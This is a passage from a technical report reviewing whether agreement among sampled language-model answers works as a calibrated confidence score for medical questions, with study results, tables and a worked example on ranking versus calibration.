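| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 gives the model no new information about the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the temperature applies to every token of the reasoning, so its effect on the final answers is harder to predict, but a low temperature still makes the chains more alike.

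Lyu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula at 0.7 and Han and colleagues at 1.0. An agreement rate of 0.80 may therefore mean something different in each study. A hospital that changed its model's temperature would need to check the calibration again.

### From mathematics to medical exams

Wang and colleagues concluded that self-consistency improves calibration as well as accuracy. They tested accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions, but their main evidence about confidence is a link between agreement and accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems. This link supports using agreement to rank answers, but they didn't report an ECE or compare the agreement rate with accuracy.

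"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tests weighting each vote by the probability of the whole reply, averaged over its tokens. On school mathematics problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 74.1% with weighted votes and 74.4% with a plain count. The model gave its right and wrong replies similar probabilities, so in this test the weights added little to the information in the vote count.

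Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to medical questions in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. They used Flan-PaLM, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. They sampled 11 chains of thought per question to measure accuracy and 41 to test confidence. In the confidence test, they withheld the 45% of MedQA answers with the least agreement, and the model got 82.5% of the rest right, compared with 67.6% of the full set in the main test.

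If overall accuracy was about the same with 41 samples, roughly half of the answers the model withheld would have been right. Agreement therefore separated a more accurate group of answers from a less accurate one. But Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary, and it tests only how well agreement ranks answers. The model was also more than 50 times the size of a small model as defined in this report.

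### Explanations, scale and sample size

Lyu and colleagues ran a much broader test, with eleven models and nine sets of reasoning questions, none of them medical. The sets covered school mathematics, questions that need several facts, planning for a robot and family relationships. The researchers took 40 samples per question and used five prompts. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other four asked for some form of explanation first.

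The table gives the Brier scores for seven of the models, averaged over tasks and prompts. A confidence of 0.5 on every answer would score 0.250.

| Model | Agreement rate | Entropy-based | Top-two gap | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.232 | 0.241 | 0.235 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 |
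| Olmo 7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo 7B, also trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

All three vote-based scores beat token probability in every model. Token probability here is the average over the entire output, including any reasoning, rather than the probability of the answer letter alone. The table therefore can't show whether 40 samples would beat the answer letter's probability, which takes much less computation and ranked the direct answers of Llama 3.1 8B fairly well on MedQA. All three vote-based scores also beat stated confidence in Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the three models where Lyu and colleagues compared them. In GPT-4, the agreement rate had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two forms of stated confidence.

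Larger models had better Brier scores, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the improvement from LLaMA 7B to 70B may come from more correct answers. The same may be true of the gains from asking for an explanation first, which were less consistent in small models. Explanations improved the scores of the GPT models, LLaMA 13B and 70B, and both versions of Mistral 7B, but LLaMA 7B scored about the same with every prompt. For Olmo 7B, the paper reports no such benefit in one place and a benefit for the two tuned versions in another.

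Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened the scores of both Mistral and Olmo. Nearly all models that a hospital would use have had this training. After further training on human preferences, Olmo's scores were slightly worse than those of a constant 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues recommend the agreement rate for most models, but the entropy-based score or the top-two gap for models trained on human preferences. One possible reason is that this training makes replies more alike and so inflates the agreement rate, while the other two scores are usually lower. The recommendation is based on one pair of Olmo models and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ from the open models in other ways that could also explain the pattern.

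Three to five samples already gave a much better estimate than one, and the Brier score usually levelled off after 15 to 20. These results come from GPT-3.5 on four of the datasets, one of which showed no clear improvement. They fit the guessing example, where going from 5 to 20 samples halves the excess and going from 20 to 40 removes much less.

### Medical multiple-choice questions

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula looked for the same signal in their five Gemma and MedGemma models. They counted how many different options appeared among the five sampled answers to each of 7,200 four-option medical questions. The paper gives some of the shares below, and the rest follow from its averages. The last column shows what random guessing would produce.

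| Different answers among five | Vote right | Vote wrong | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| 3 | about 31% | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| 4 | about 5% | 16.0% | 23.4% |

The sampled answers were spread almost as widely as random guesses when the vote was wrong, and were more concentrated when it was right. The vote shares imply an AUROC of about 0.73 for predicting whether the vote is right. If half of the votes were right, a hospital that accepted only unanimous answers would get answers to only 8% of its questions, and about 96% of those answers would be correct.

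The count of different answers is a rough measure, since it is two for both a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split. The analysis also pools the five models. Combining a large model that is often right and consistent with a small one that is often wrong and erratic would produce a difference between the columns even if the count did not help predict either model's errors. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula describe agreement as a calibration signal, but they report no ECE, so their result is about ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

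Han and colleagues gave four commercial models 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with images and a short history. They collected 20 answers per case from each model, each with a stated confidence. Besides the usual scores, they devised a Top Weighted Score, which multiplies each option's share of the votes by the mean confidence stated with those votes and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 answers are A with a mean confidence of 80% and 8 are B with a mean of 90%, the results are 0.6 × 80 = 48 for A and 0.4 × 90 = 36 for B, so the score is 48.

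Each cell gives the correctness AUROC, then the ECE. Stated confidence comes from the first reply alone.

| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Stated confidence | Agreement rate | Entropy-based | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.532, 0.208 | 0.790, 0.168 | 0.779, 0.119 | 0.826, 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719, 0.176 | 0.740, 0.206 | 0.755, 0.140 | 0.767, 0.098 |
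| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.706, 0.340 | 0.668, 0.304 | 0.671, 0.266 | 0.676, 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597, 0.468 | 0.577, 0.413 | 0.576, 0.377 | 0.629, 0.356 |

Votes ranked Gemini's answers much better than stated confidence did, but ranked Claude's and GPT-4o's slightly worse. For GPT-5, the agreement rate had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence but also a higher ECE. With only 94 cases, these small differences may be due to chance.

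The Top Weighted Score had the highest AUROC in three models and a lower ECE than the agreement rate in all four. Much of the gain in ECE comes from how the score is calculated. It is a vote share multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can't exceed the agreement rate, and lowering the confidence of an overconfident model tends to improve its ECE. The higher AUROC is better evidence that stated confidence adds information beyond the votes. But Han and colleagues designed the score after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new cases.

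They concluded that about ten replies per case were enough. Twenty replies took GPT-5 an average of 29 minutes, compared with 71 seconds for one. Running the replies in parallel would save time but not computation.

### Diagnoses without answer options

Agreement has also worked fairly well as a confidence score on open-ended questions. One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters on exam questions with the answer options removed, published case reports and newly written cases, and doctors graded the answers. The researchers sampled 15 replies per question, nearly always with chain-of-thought prompting, and measured agreement in two ways. In one, GPT-4 counted how many replies matched the most common answer. In the other, a program turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were.

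The similarity score ranked diagnoses best overall, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, but nearly all its values fell between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of accuracy. A hospital would need to recalibrate it on cases with known answers before reading it as a probability. GPT-4's count ranked answers slightly less well, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.74, but was better calibrated without adjustment. Stated confidence was too high almost everywhere, though it ranked the newer Llama model's diagnoses better than agreement did. Changing the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 didn't change the ranking, so temperature may mainly affect the size of the scores.

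Most of the measures were worse at ranking treatment choices than diagnoses. Several treatments can be reasonable for one patient, so a divided vote may reflect real alternatives as well as errors.

Ren and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after comparing 27 confidence measures, 13 of which used agreement among samples. They used 171 synthetic consultations from DDXPlus, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 MedQA cases with the answer options removed. They asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis after revealing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each patient's information. Accuracy rose steadily with more information, so a good measure of confidence should have risen too. The table gives the correlation between confidence and accuracy.

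| Model and score | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, agreement rate | 0.555 | 0.285 | 0.865 |
| Llama 3.1, semantic entropy | 0.722 | 0.510 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1, stated confidence | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.972 |
| GPT-4.1, agreement rate | 0.105 | 0.356 | 0.834 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.989 |

Agreement correlated with accuracy on the exam cases but not reliably on the consultations. Each correlation is based on only six points, though, and a high correlation doesn't mean good calibration. A score that rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while accuracy rose from 20% to 60% could correlate perfectly with accuracy. Ren and colleagues also measured AUROC, or how well each score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The pattern was similar, with agreement-based measures doing best on MedQA and stated confidence doing best on the other two sets.

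Ren and colleagues argue that agreement is an even less reliable measure of confidence on medical data because some diseases are far more common than others. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, and the sampled answers should be divided among them. A model that has seen flu much more often in its training text may answer "flu" nearly every time and so appear almost certain. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with an example and didn't run the same measures on non-medical questions. Another possible cause is the amount of information the model receives. An exam case usually contains the findings that settle the diagnosis, while a patient's first few sentences often don't, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the findings support a diagnosis or the model gives it by default.

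## Wrong answers that repeat across samples

Ten doctors voting on a diagnosis may have different gaps in their knowledge, but ten samples from one model come from the same parameters and so share the same knowledge. The model's answers tend to vary when it lacks the relevant fact, which makes low agreement a useful warning, but if it has learned something false, all ten samples may give the same wrong answer.

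### Guesses and false beliefs

The table shows invented votes for the gout question, where the correct answer is B, colchicine.

| What the model has learned | A | B | C | D | Agreement rate | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colchicine treats acute gout | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Right |
| Nothing useful | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | Wrong |
| Allopurinol treats acute gout | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Wrong |

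The agreement rate across samples identifies guesses, but it gives a false belief the same score as real knowledge. Taking 40 samples instead of 10 wouldn't help, because the model would probably repeat the same wrong answer all 40 times.

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) includes a question about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a disease in which benign tumours grow on the bones. MedGemma 1.5 4B named the gene GNAS, but the reference answer is EXT1 and EXT2. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the mean over ten runs was 0.00.

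Although the samples are separate draws, they are correlated, because some questions are easy for the model every time and others are hard every time. Suppose each of m samples is right with average probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives the variance of the number of right samples as

p(1 − p) × (m + m(m − 1)ρ).

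If m samples are independent and each is right with probability p, the share of right samples has variance p(1 − p)/m. A correlation of ρ between samples multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so m correlated samples are equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten samples are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 2.

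The correlation between samples can be very high in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. All ten answers were right on 963 questions, none were right on 729, and some were right on the other 308. If those 308 were spread evenly from one to nine right answers, ρ would be about 0.87, and the ten samples would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

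Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, but a hospital couldn't use the underlying score as a measure of confidence, because it is the number of *correct* samples, which no one can count without the answer key. The 729 questions also don't show how often all ten samples give the same wrong answer, because ten wrong answers to a trivia question may all be different.

### Unanimous answers to medical questions

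In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight reasoned answers per question from Qwen3-8B on four sets of medical questions and counted the questions where all eight gave the same wrong answer.

| Test | Questions with a unanimous vote | Unanimous votes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
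| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous votes were wrong. Guessing can't explain them, since a model guessing among four options would give the same wrong answer eight times on only about one question in 22,000. On MedXpertQA, overall accuracy was close to chance, but the model was unanimous on more than a quarter of the questions, far more often than it would have been by guessing.

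Every vote in the last column is unanimous (an agreement rate of 1.0), but accuracy ranges from 86.6% down to 21.0%. Accuracy also depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained to reason, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous votes on MedQA.

Free-text answers can be just as stable. Buskila put 100 consumer-health questions to four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and question set, 76 to 99% of the replies had unique wording, but their meaning hardly changed. The average similarity between runs was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical.

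That scale is compressed, since the models' answers, many of them judged poor, also scored about 0.85 for similarity to the reference answers. But it can still be used to compare models. On one of the two question sets, Gemma 3 4B was as consistent between runs as GPT-4.1 nano, with a similarity of 0.958 for both, even though its mean quality score was lower (0.460 against 0.733).

### When disagreement detects errors

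*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest medical test of whether disagreement between samples reveals errors. The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 12 prompting techniques, from direct answering to several rounds of checking, on five datasets with seven open-weight models, running each combination with ten random seeds.

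More elaborate prompting didn't reliably improve accuracy. After correction for the number of tests, accuracy was significantly better than the baseline in 52 of 176 comparisons across the four main models and significantly worse in 54. Techniques that reasoned in a single pass raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points, while those that checked their answers in several passes lowered it by 1.5. The best technique raised it by 2.9 points.

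Separately, the researchers sampled ten direct answers to each question. Voting on them changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. They then used the entropy of the ten answers to detect errors. The last column shows how much accuracy rose when they kept only the more confident half of the answers.

| Dataset | Task | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
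| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Research questions answered yes, no or maybe | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where patients go after the emergency department | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the differences between the tasks to how arbitrary the errors were. On LongHealth, average agreement across samples was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On the emergency-department task, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, so the models repeated their mistakes almost as consistently as their right answers. Disagreement detected errors there only slightly better than chance.

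Wrong answers may also repeat, even when the model is unsure, because there are few possible answers. PubMedQA allows only three, and patients leaving an emergency department usually go to one of a few destinations, such as a ward or home.

The average agreement rates are a better guide to calibration than the AUROC of 0.73, which doesn't establish it. If a is the accuracy on LongHealth, the mean agreement is 0.94a + 0.77(1 − a), which equals a only when a is about 0.93. At any lower accuracy, the agreement rate would be too high on average. For the emergency-department task, the break-even accuracy is about 0.82, which few small models reach on hard medical questions.

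### Errors among high-agreement answers

Answers with a calibrated score of at least 0.8 should be wrong no more than 20% of the time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this on graduate-level science questions from GPQA and on competition mathematics, but not on medical questions. Fifty-three students in a university course each ran models from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family and took 50 samples per question. The table gives the GPQA results.

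| Model and prompt | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Error rate among them | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, plain prompt | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 59% | 39% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

The largest model had the worst calibration. When a group of students compared it with the mini version on the same questions, its samples agreed more on average (0.89 against 0.82), but its votes were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). The mini version's error rate with a plain prompt varied from 36% to 43% between groups of students.

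Chain-of-thought made the mini version's agreement rate better calibrated. When the same students ran both prompts on the same questions, average agreement barely moved, from 0.80 to 0.79. The accuracy of the vote rose from 52% to 58%, although the interval for that gain just includes zero. Calibration therefore improved because more answers were right, and it may not improve in a small medical model that doesn't gain accuracy from reasoning.

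### Familiar cues

A model may repeat a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to reject it. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions, written by doctors, in which familiar details suggest a standard answer that one further detail rules out. In one, a patient taking a blood thinner seems likely to have a brain bleed, but was born without a brain. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect.

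Five physicians averaged 66% on the test, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and used the agreement between runs as a measure of the model's confidence. Even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini were more overconfident still. This fits the idea that a familiar cue leads every sample to follow the same reasoning.

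However, the measured overconfidence may be partly due to the method. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, and varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Samples taken this way would often agree, whether or not the model was likely to be right. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may be misled by fewer of these questions.

### Shuffling the options

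One partial remedy is to shuffle the options for each sample and count the votes by content instead of by letter. Suppose a model tends to choose A when uncertain. If allopurinol is always option A, all ten votes may go to it. If the options are shuffled, A stands for different drugs across the samples, so the votes scatter and the agreement rate falls. Shuffling doesn't help if the model has wrongly learned that allopurinol treats acute gout, because it will choose allopurinol whichever letter the drug has.

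Ding randomly reordered the answer options in 48 GPQA questions twice. The same option won under every order on 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1, so much of these models' apparent agreement depended on the order of the options.

Small models change fewer answers in some other tests. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that shuffling all the options on 20-option questions changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options that the models had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. A hospital that tried shuffling as a remedy would therefore need to shuffle the whole list, including the implausible options.

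A model can change its answer when the options are shuffled even if it has no preference for a position. On law-school admission questions, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers after a shuffle. About as many answers became right as became wrong, and the paper attributes the changes to randomness. Resampling without shuffling might have exposed the same uncertainty.

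Any benefit from shuffling the answer options in medical questions lies in the confidence score. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models on six medical question sets by less than one percentage point. The average can stay the same even when many individual answers change. None of these four studies tested whether votes over shuffled options are better calibrated than ordinary votes.

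### Rewording the question

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on the same medical questions in five styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a physician. The temperature was zero so that only the wording varied.

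Gemma 2 2B gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of 200 MedQA questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy on those 127 questions was therefore 39%, almost the same as its 40% on the whole set, so for this model, getting the same answer after rewording was no evidence that the answer was right.

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 2B may have learned its confidence from the larger model Google used to train it, but didn't test this. Ding's results show that the problem isn't limited to very small models. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, meaning at least 80% agreement among the samples and at most 30% of them correct. Some of these results may be due to faults in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

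Rewording a prompt can also create disagreement that has little to do with the medical question. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0% on MedQA when given only the question and 26.5% when told to answer as a physician. The result of a vote that included the physician prompt would partly reflect how poorly the model handles role-play.

### Voting across different models

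Other models may lack a particular false belief, which makes them a more promising check. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five general models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. Let s_self be the average similarity in meaning among one model's own answers, and s_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of the group. They add two kinds of uncertainty:

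total uncertainty = (1 − s_self) + (s_self − s_cross) = 1 − s_cross

If one model outputs GNAS every time and the others output EXT1 and EXT2, s_self is close to 1 and the first term is close to zero. The second term is large because the models disagree. If they all output GNAS, both terms are small and the error goes undetected.

Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5% of answers that were most consistent across a model's samples. Among these, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Taking two samples from each of five models also ranked answers better than taking ten from one model. The tasks included trivia, translation and summarising but not clinical questions, and the result is about ranking, not calibration.

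Different models often make the same mistakes, though. On questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

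Besides shared errors, another possible reason the vote did worse than the best model is that a simple majority counts weak and strong models equally. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found that the smaller models from six providers trailed their larger counterparts by 8.7 percentage points on medical exam questions.

It matters somewhat which models are paired. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture make more similar errors, so MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B would be a poor pair. More accurate models also make more similar errors, which limits what a hospital can gain by upgrading all its models.

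Even choosing models for their diversity brings only a small improvement. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models chosen to differ gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, versus 15.4 for other groups that answered the same number of questions. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the figures were 5.0 and 5.1, which is no clear difference.

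### Challenging a unanimous answer

Wang, Wang and Yang tried a more direct check on unanimous votes. Their program searched a medical library for evidence against the model's answer, then had the model answer eight more times with that evidence in the prompt. With Qwen3-8B, the majority vote changed for 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, but for only 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed more easily, including as many as 28.3% of the right ones.

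The content of the evidence seems to matter. On MedQA, telling Qwen3-8B to play devil's advocate without supplying any documents overturned none of the 746 unanimous votes, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong ones. When given the opposing evidence with a neutral instruction, the model abandoned 12.0% of its wrong answers and 3.6% of its right ones. This caught about 12 of the 100 errors and raised about 23 false alarms. The other 88 wrong answers still had unanimous or majority support.

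## When confidence ranks answers better but is less well calibrated

Some wrong answers repeat across samples, so the highest confidence scores from voting are often too high. These scores can still help separate right answers from wrong ones, so after voting, a model's confidence may rank its answers better but match its accuracy less well.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. It then samples several replies per question, picks the most common answer, and uses the share of replies that gave that answer as its confidence. To keep the example simple, assume the model still gets 60 questions right.

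| | Answers | Right | Confidence | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before voting | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After voting, unanimous | 70 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| After voting, divided | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Before voting, calibration is perfect, with an ECE of 0. Right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.50. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.240.

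After voting, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 50 × 20 = 1,000 of them, the right answer has a confidence of 1.0 and the wrong one 0.6. Another 1,200 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 1,600 / 2,400 = 0.67. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.28. The Brier score is (20 + 8.8) / 100 = 0.288, where the 20 comes from the wrong answers at full confidence and the 8.8 from the divided votes.

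Replacing each score with the observed accuracy of its group changes 1.0 to 0.71 and 0.6 to 0.33. The order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Agreement rate | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.288 |
| Observed accuracy of each group | 0.67 | 0 | 0.210 |

The Brier score can be split into parts that show what happened. If ā is the overall accuracy and each group g contains n_g answers with the same confidence, then

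Brier = ā(1 − ā) − Σ (n_g / N) × (acc_g − ā)² + Σ (n_g / N) × (conf_g − acc_g)².

The middle term measures how well the scores separate groups with different accuracies, and the last measures how far the scores are from those accuracies. For the agreement rate, the sum is 0.240 − 0.030 + 0.078 = 0.288. The votes added useful information, which lowered the sum by 0.030, but the agreement rate was on the wrong scale, which raised it by 0.078. Correcting the scale removes the 0.078 increase without losing the 0.030 reduction.

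A hospital could use the votes even without correcting the confidence values. If a doctor has time to check 30 of the 100 answers, checking the 30 with divided votes finds 20 of the 40 errors, whereas checking 30 at random finds 12 on average. But a hospital that took a confidence of 1.0 literally would accept 70 answers unchecked, and 20 of them would be wrong. The corrected values of 0.71 and 0.33 come from the answer key for these same questions, so in practice the hospital would need other labelled cases to estimate them.

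### Comparisons between models

Testoni and Calixto found a similar split between ranking and calibration when they compared ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,810 four-option questions from eleven specialties, including cardiology, paediatrics and less commonly tested fields such as occupational therapy. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and the main confidence score was the entropy of the chosen options.

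Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. Its AUROC was significantly higher than that of the runner-up, s1.1-32B, a reasoning model ten times its size. It had the best AUROC for all six types of question, including diagnosis and treatment, and also in obstetrics and gynaecology, where it answered only 51% of the questions correctly.

Among the larger models, too, the more accurate model was not always better calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 88.6% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 84.8%, but Llama was better calibrated, by a margin of borderline statistical significance.

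Part of the small model's poor calibration may come from how Testoni and Calixto measured it. For some analyses they averaged the ECE with the Brier score, which also depends on accuracy. Entropy also isn't a probability, so its ECE depends on how the researchers rescale it.

The small model's high AUROC also needs careful interpretation, because each model's AUROC depends on its own set of errors. Llama-3.2-3B may come first partly because more of its errors are guesses, which voting exposes more easily than wrong answers the model gives consistently. If it answers 55% of questions correctly, a hospital can't get correct answers to more than 55% of them from it, even if its confidence ranks the answers perfectly.

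Testoni and Calixto also built a confidence score from counts of the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. These counts are not on a probability scale, so they used the answer key for 40% of the questions to fit a regression that converted the counts into confidence scores, and tested it on the rest. With one reply per question, the score came close to the entropy of ten replies in both ranking and calibration.

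### Comparisons between scores

Different ways of scoring one model's confidence can also give different results. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight confidence scores in 12 models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, including X-rays, microscope slides and photographs of the retina.

The table shows four of the scores for five of the models. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE. Option probability is the token probability of the chosen letter, and average probability is the average token probability over the whole reply. Answer spread measures how widely ten replies scatter after a separate language model converts each one into a list of numbers.

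| Model | Accuracy | Option probability | Average probability | Agreement rate | Answer spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578, 0.559 | 0.539, 0.467 | 0.508, 0.594 | 0.516, 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 0.636, 0.211 | 0.600, 0.250 | 0.609, 0.341 | 0.589, 0.232 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | 0.636, 0.203 | 0.604, 0.437 | 0.617, 0.279 | 0.583, 0.198 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.551, 0.531 | 0.542, 0.187 | 0.561, 0.390 | 0.536, 0.298 |
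| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 0.598, 0.346 | 0.513, 0.119 | 0.557, 0.444 | 0.550, 0.108 |

Option probability was among the best scores for ranking answers in 11 of the 12 models, but in several it was among the worst calibrated. In Molmo-72B, it had the highest AUROC, but its ECE was three times that of answer spread. In MedGemma-27B, option probability and average probability ranked answers about equally well, but option probability had an ECE of 0.531, compared with 0.187 for average probability.

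MedGemma-27B's average probability had the lower ECE, but its AUROC was 0.542, close to chance, and a constant confidence of 0.39 would have had an even lower ECE. A hospital that chose its confidence score by ECE alone could get one that barely helps to find errors.

The agreement rate had a lower AUROC than option probability in ten of the 12 models and a higher ECE in eleven. Lyu and colleagues' comparison left open whether votes beat the probability of the answer letter alone. Here they usually didn't, although the sampling temperature of 0.6 would have made the replies more alike and inflated agreement. Fazla and colleagues also generated ten replies for every score, including those that need only one, so the results don't show exactly how a single option probability would perform. The prompt asked for concise answers, so the study didn't test voting over long chains of thought.

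In this study, confidence tended to rank answers worst on the types of images where accuracy was lowest. This is hard to reconcile with Llama-3.2-3B's first place in Testoni and Calixto's study, and suggests that low accuracy has no consistent effect on ranking.

Fazla and colleagues then changed the questions but kept the same models and scores. They replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply but confidence barely changed, so even scores that had looked well calibrated became much too high. Confidence on the original questions still helped to predict which answers would become wrong, so the ranking remained informative even though the scores no longer matched the accuracy.

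In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested models as judges of their own answers. They report that "calibration" is largely stable across model sizes, but they measure it with correctness AUROC, which shows how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They report neither ECE nor Brier scores.

They gave five models 1,000 MedMCQA questions and two sets of general questions, and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows the correctness AUROC on MedMCQA for the largest and smallest models in the main comparison. GPT-4.1 answered 42 to 45% of the MedMCQA questions correctly and Ministral-3-3B 19 to 22%.

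| How the model judged its answers | Answers sampled | GPT-4.1 | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that its one answer is true | 1 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Probability that each answer is good, judged separately | 4 | 0.590 | 0.674 |
| Choice among its answers | 4 | 0.554 | 0.549 |
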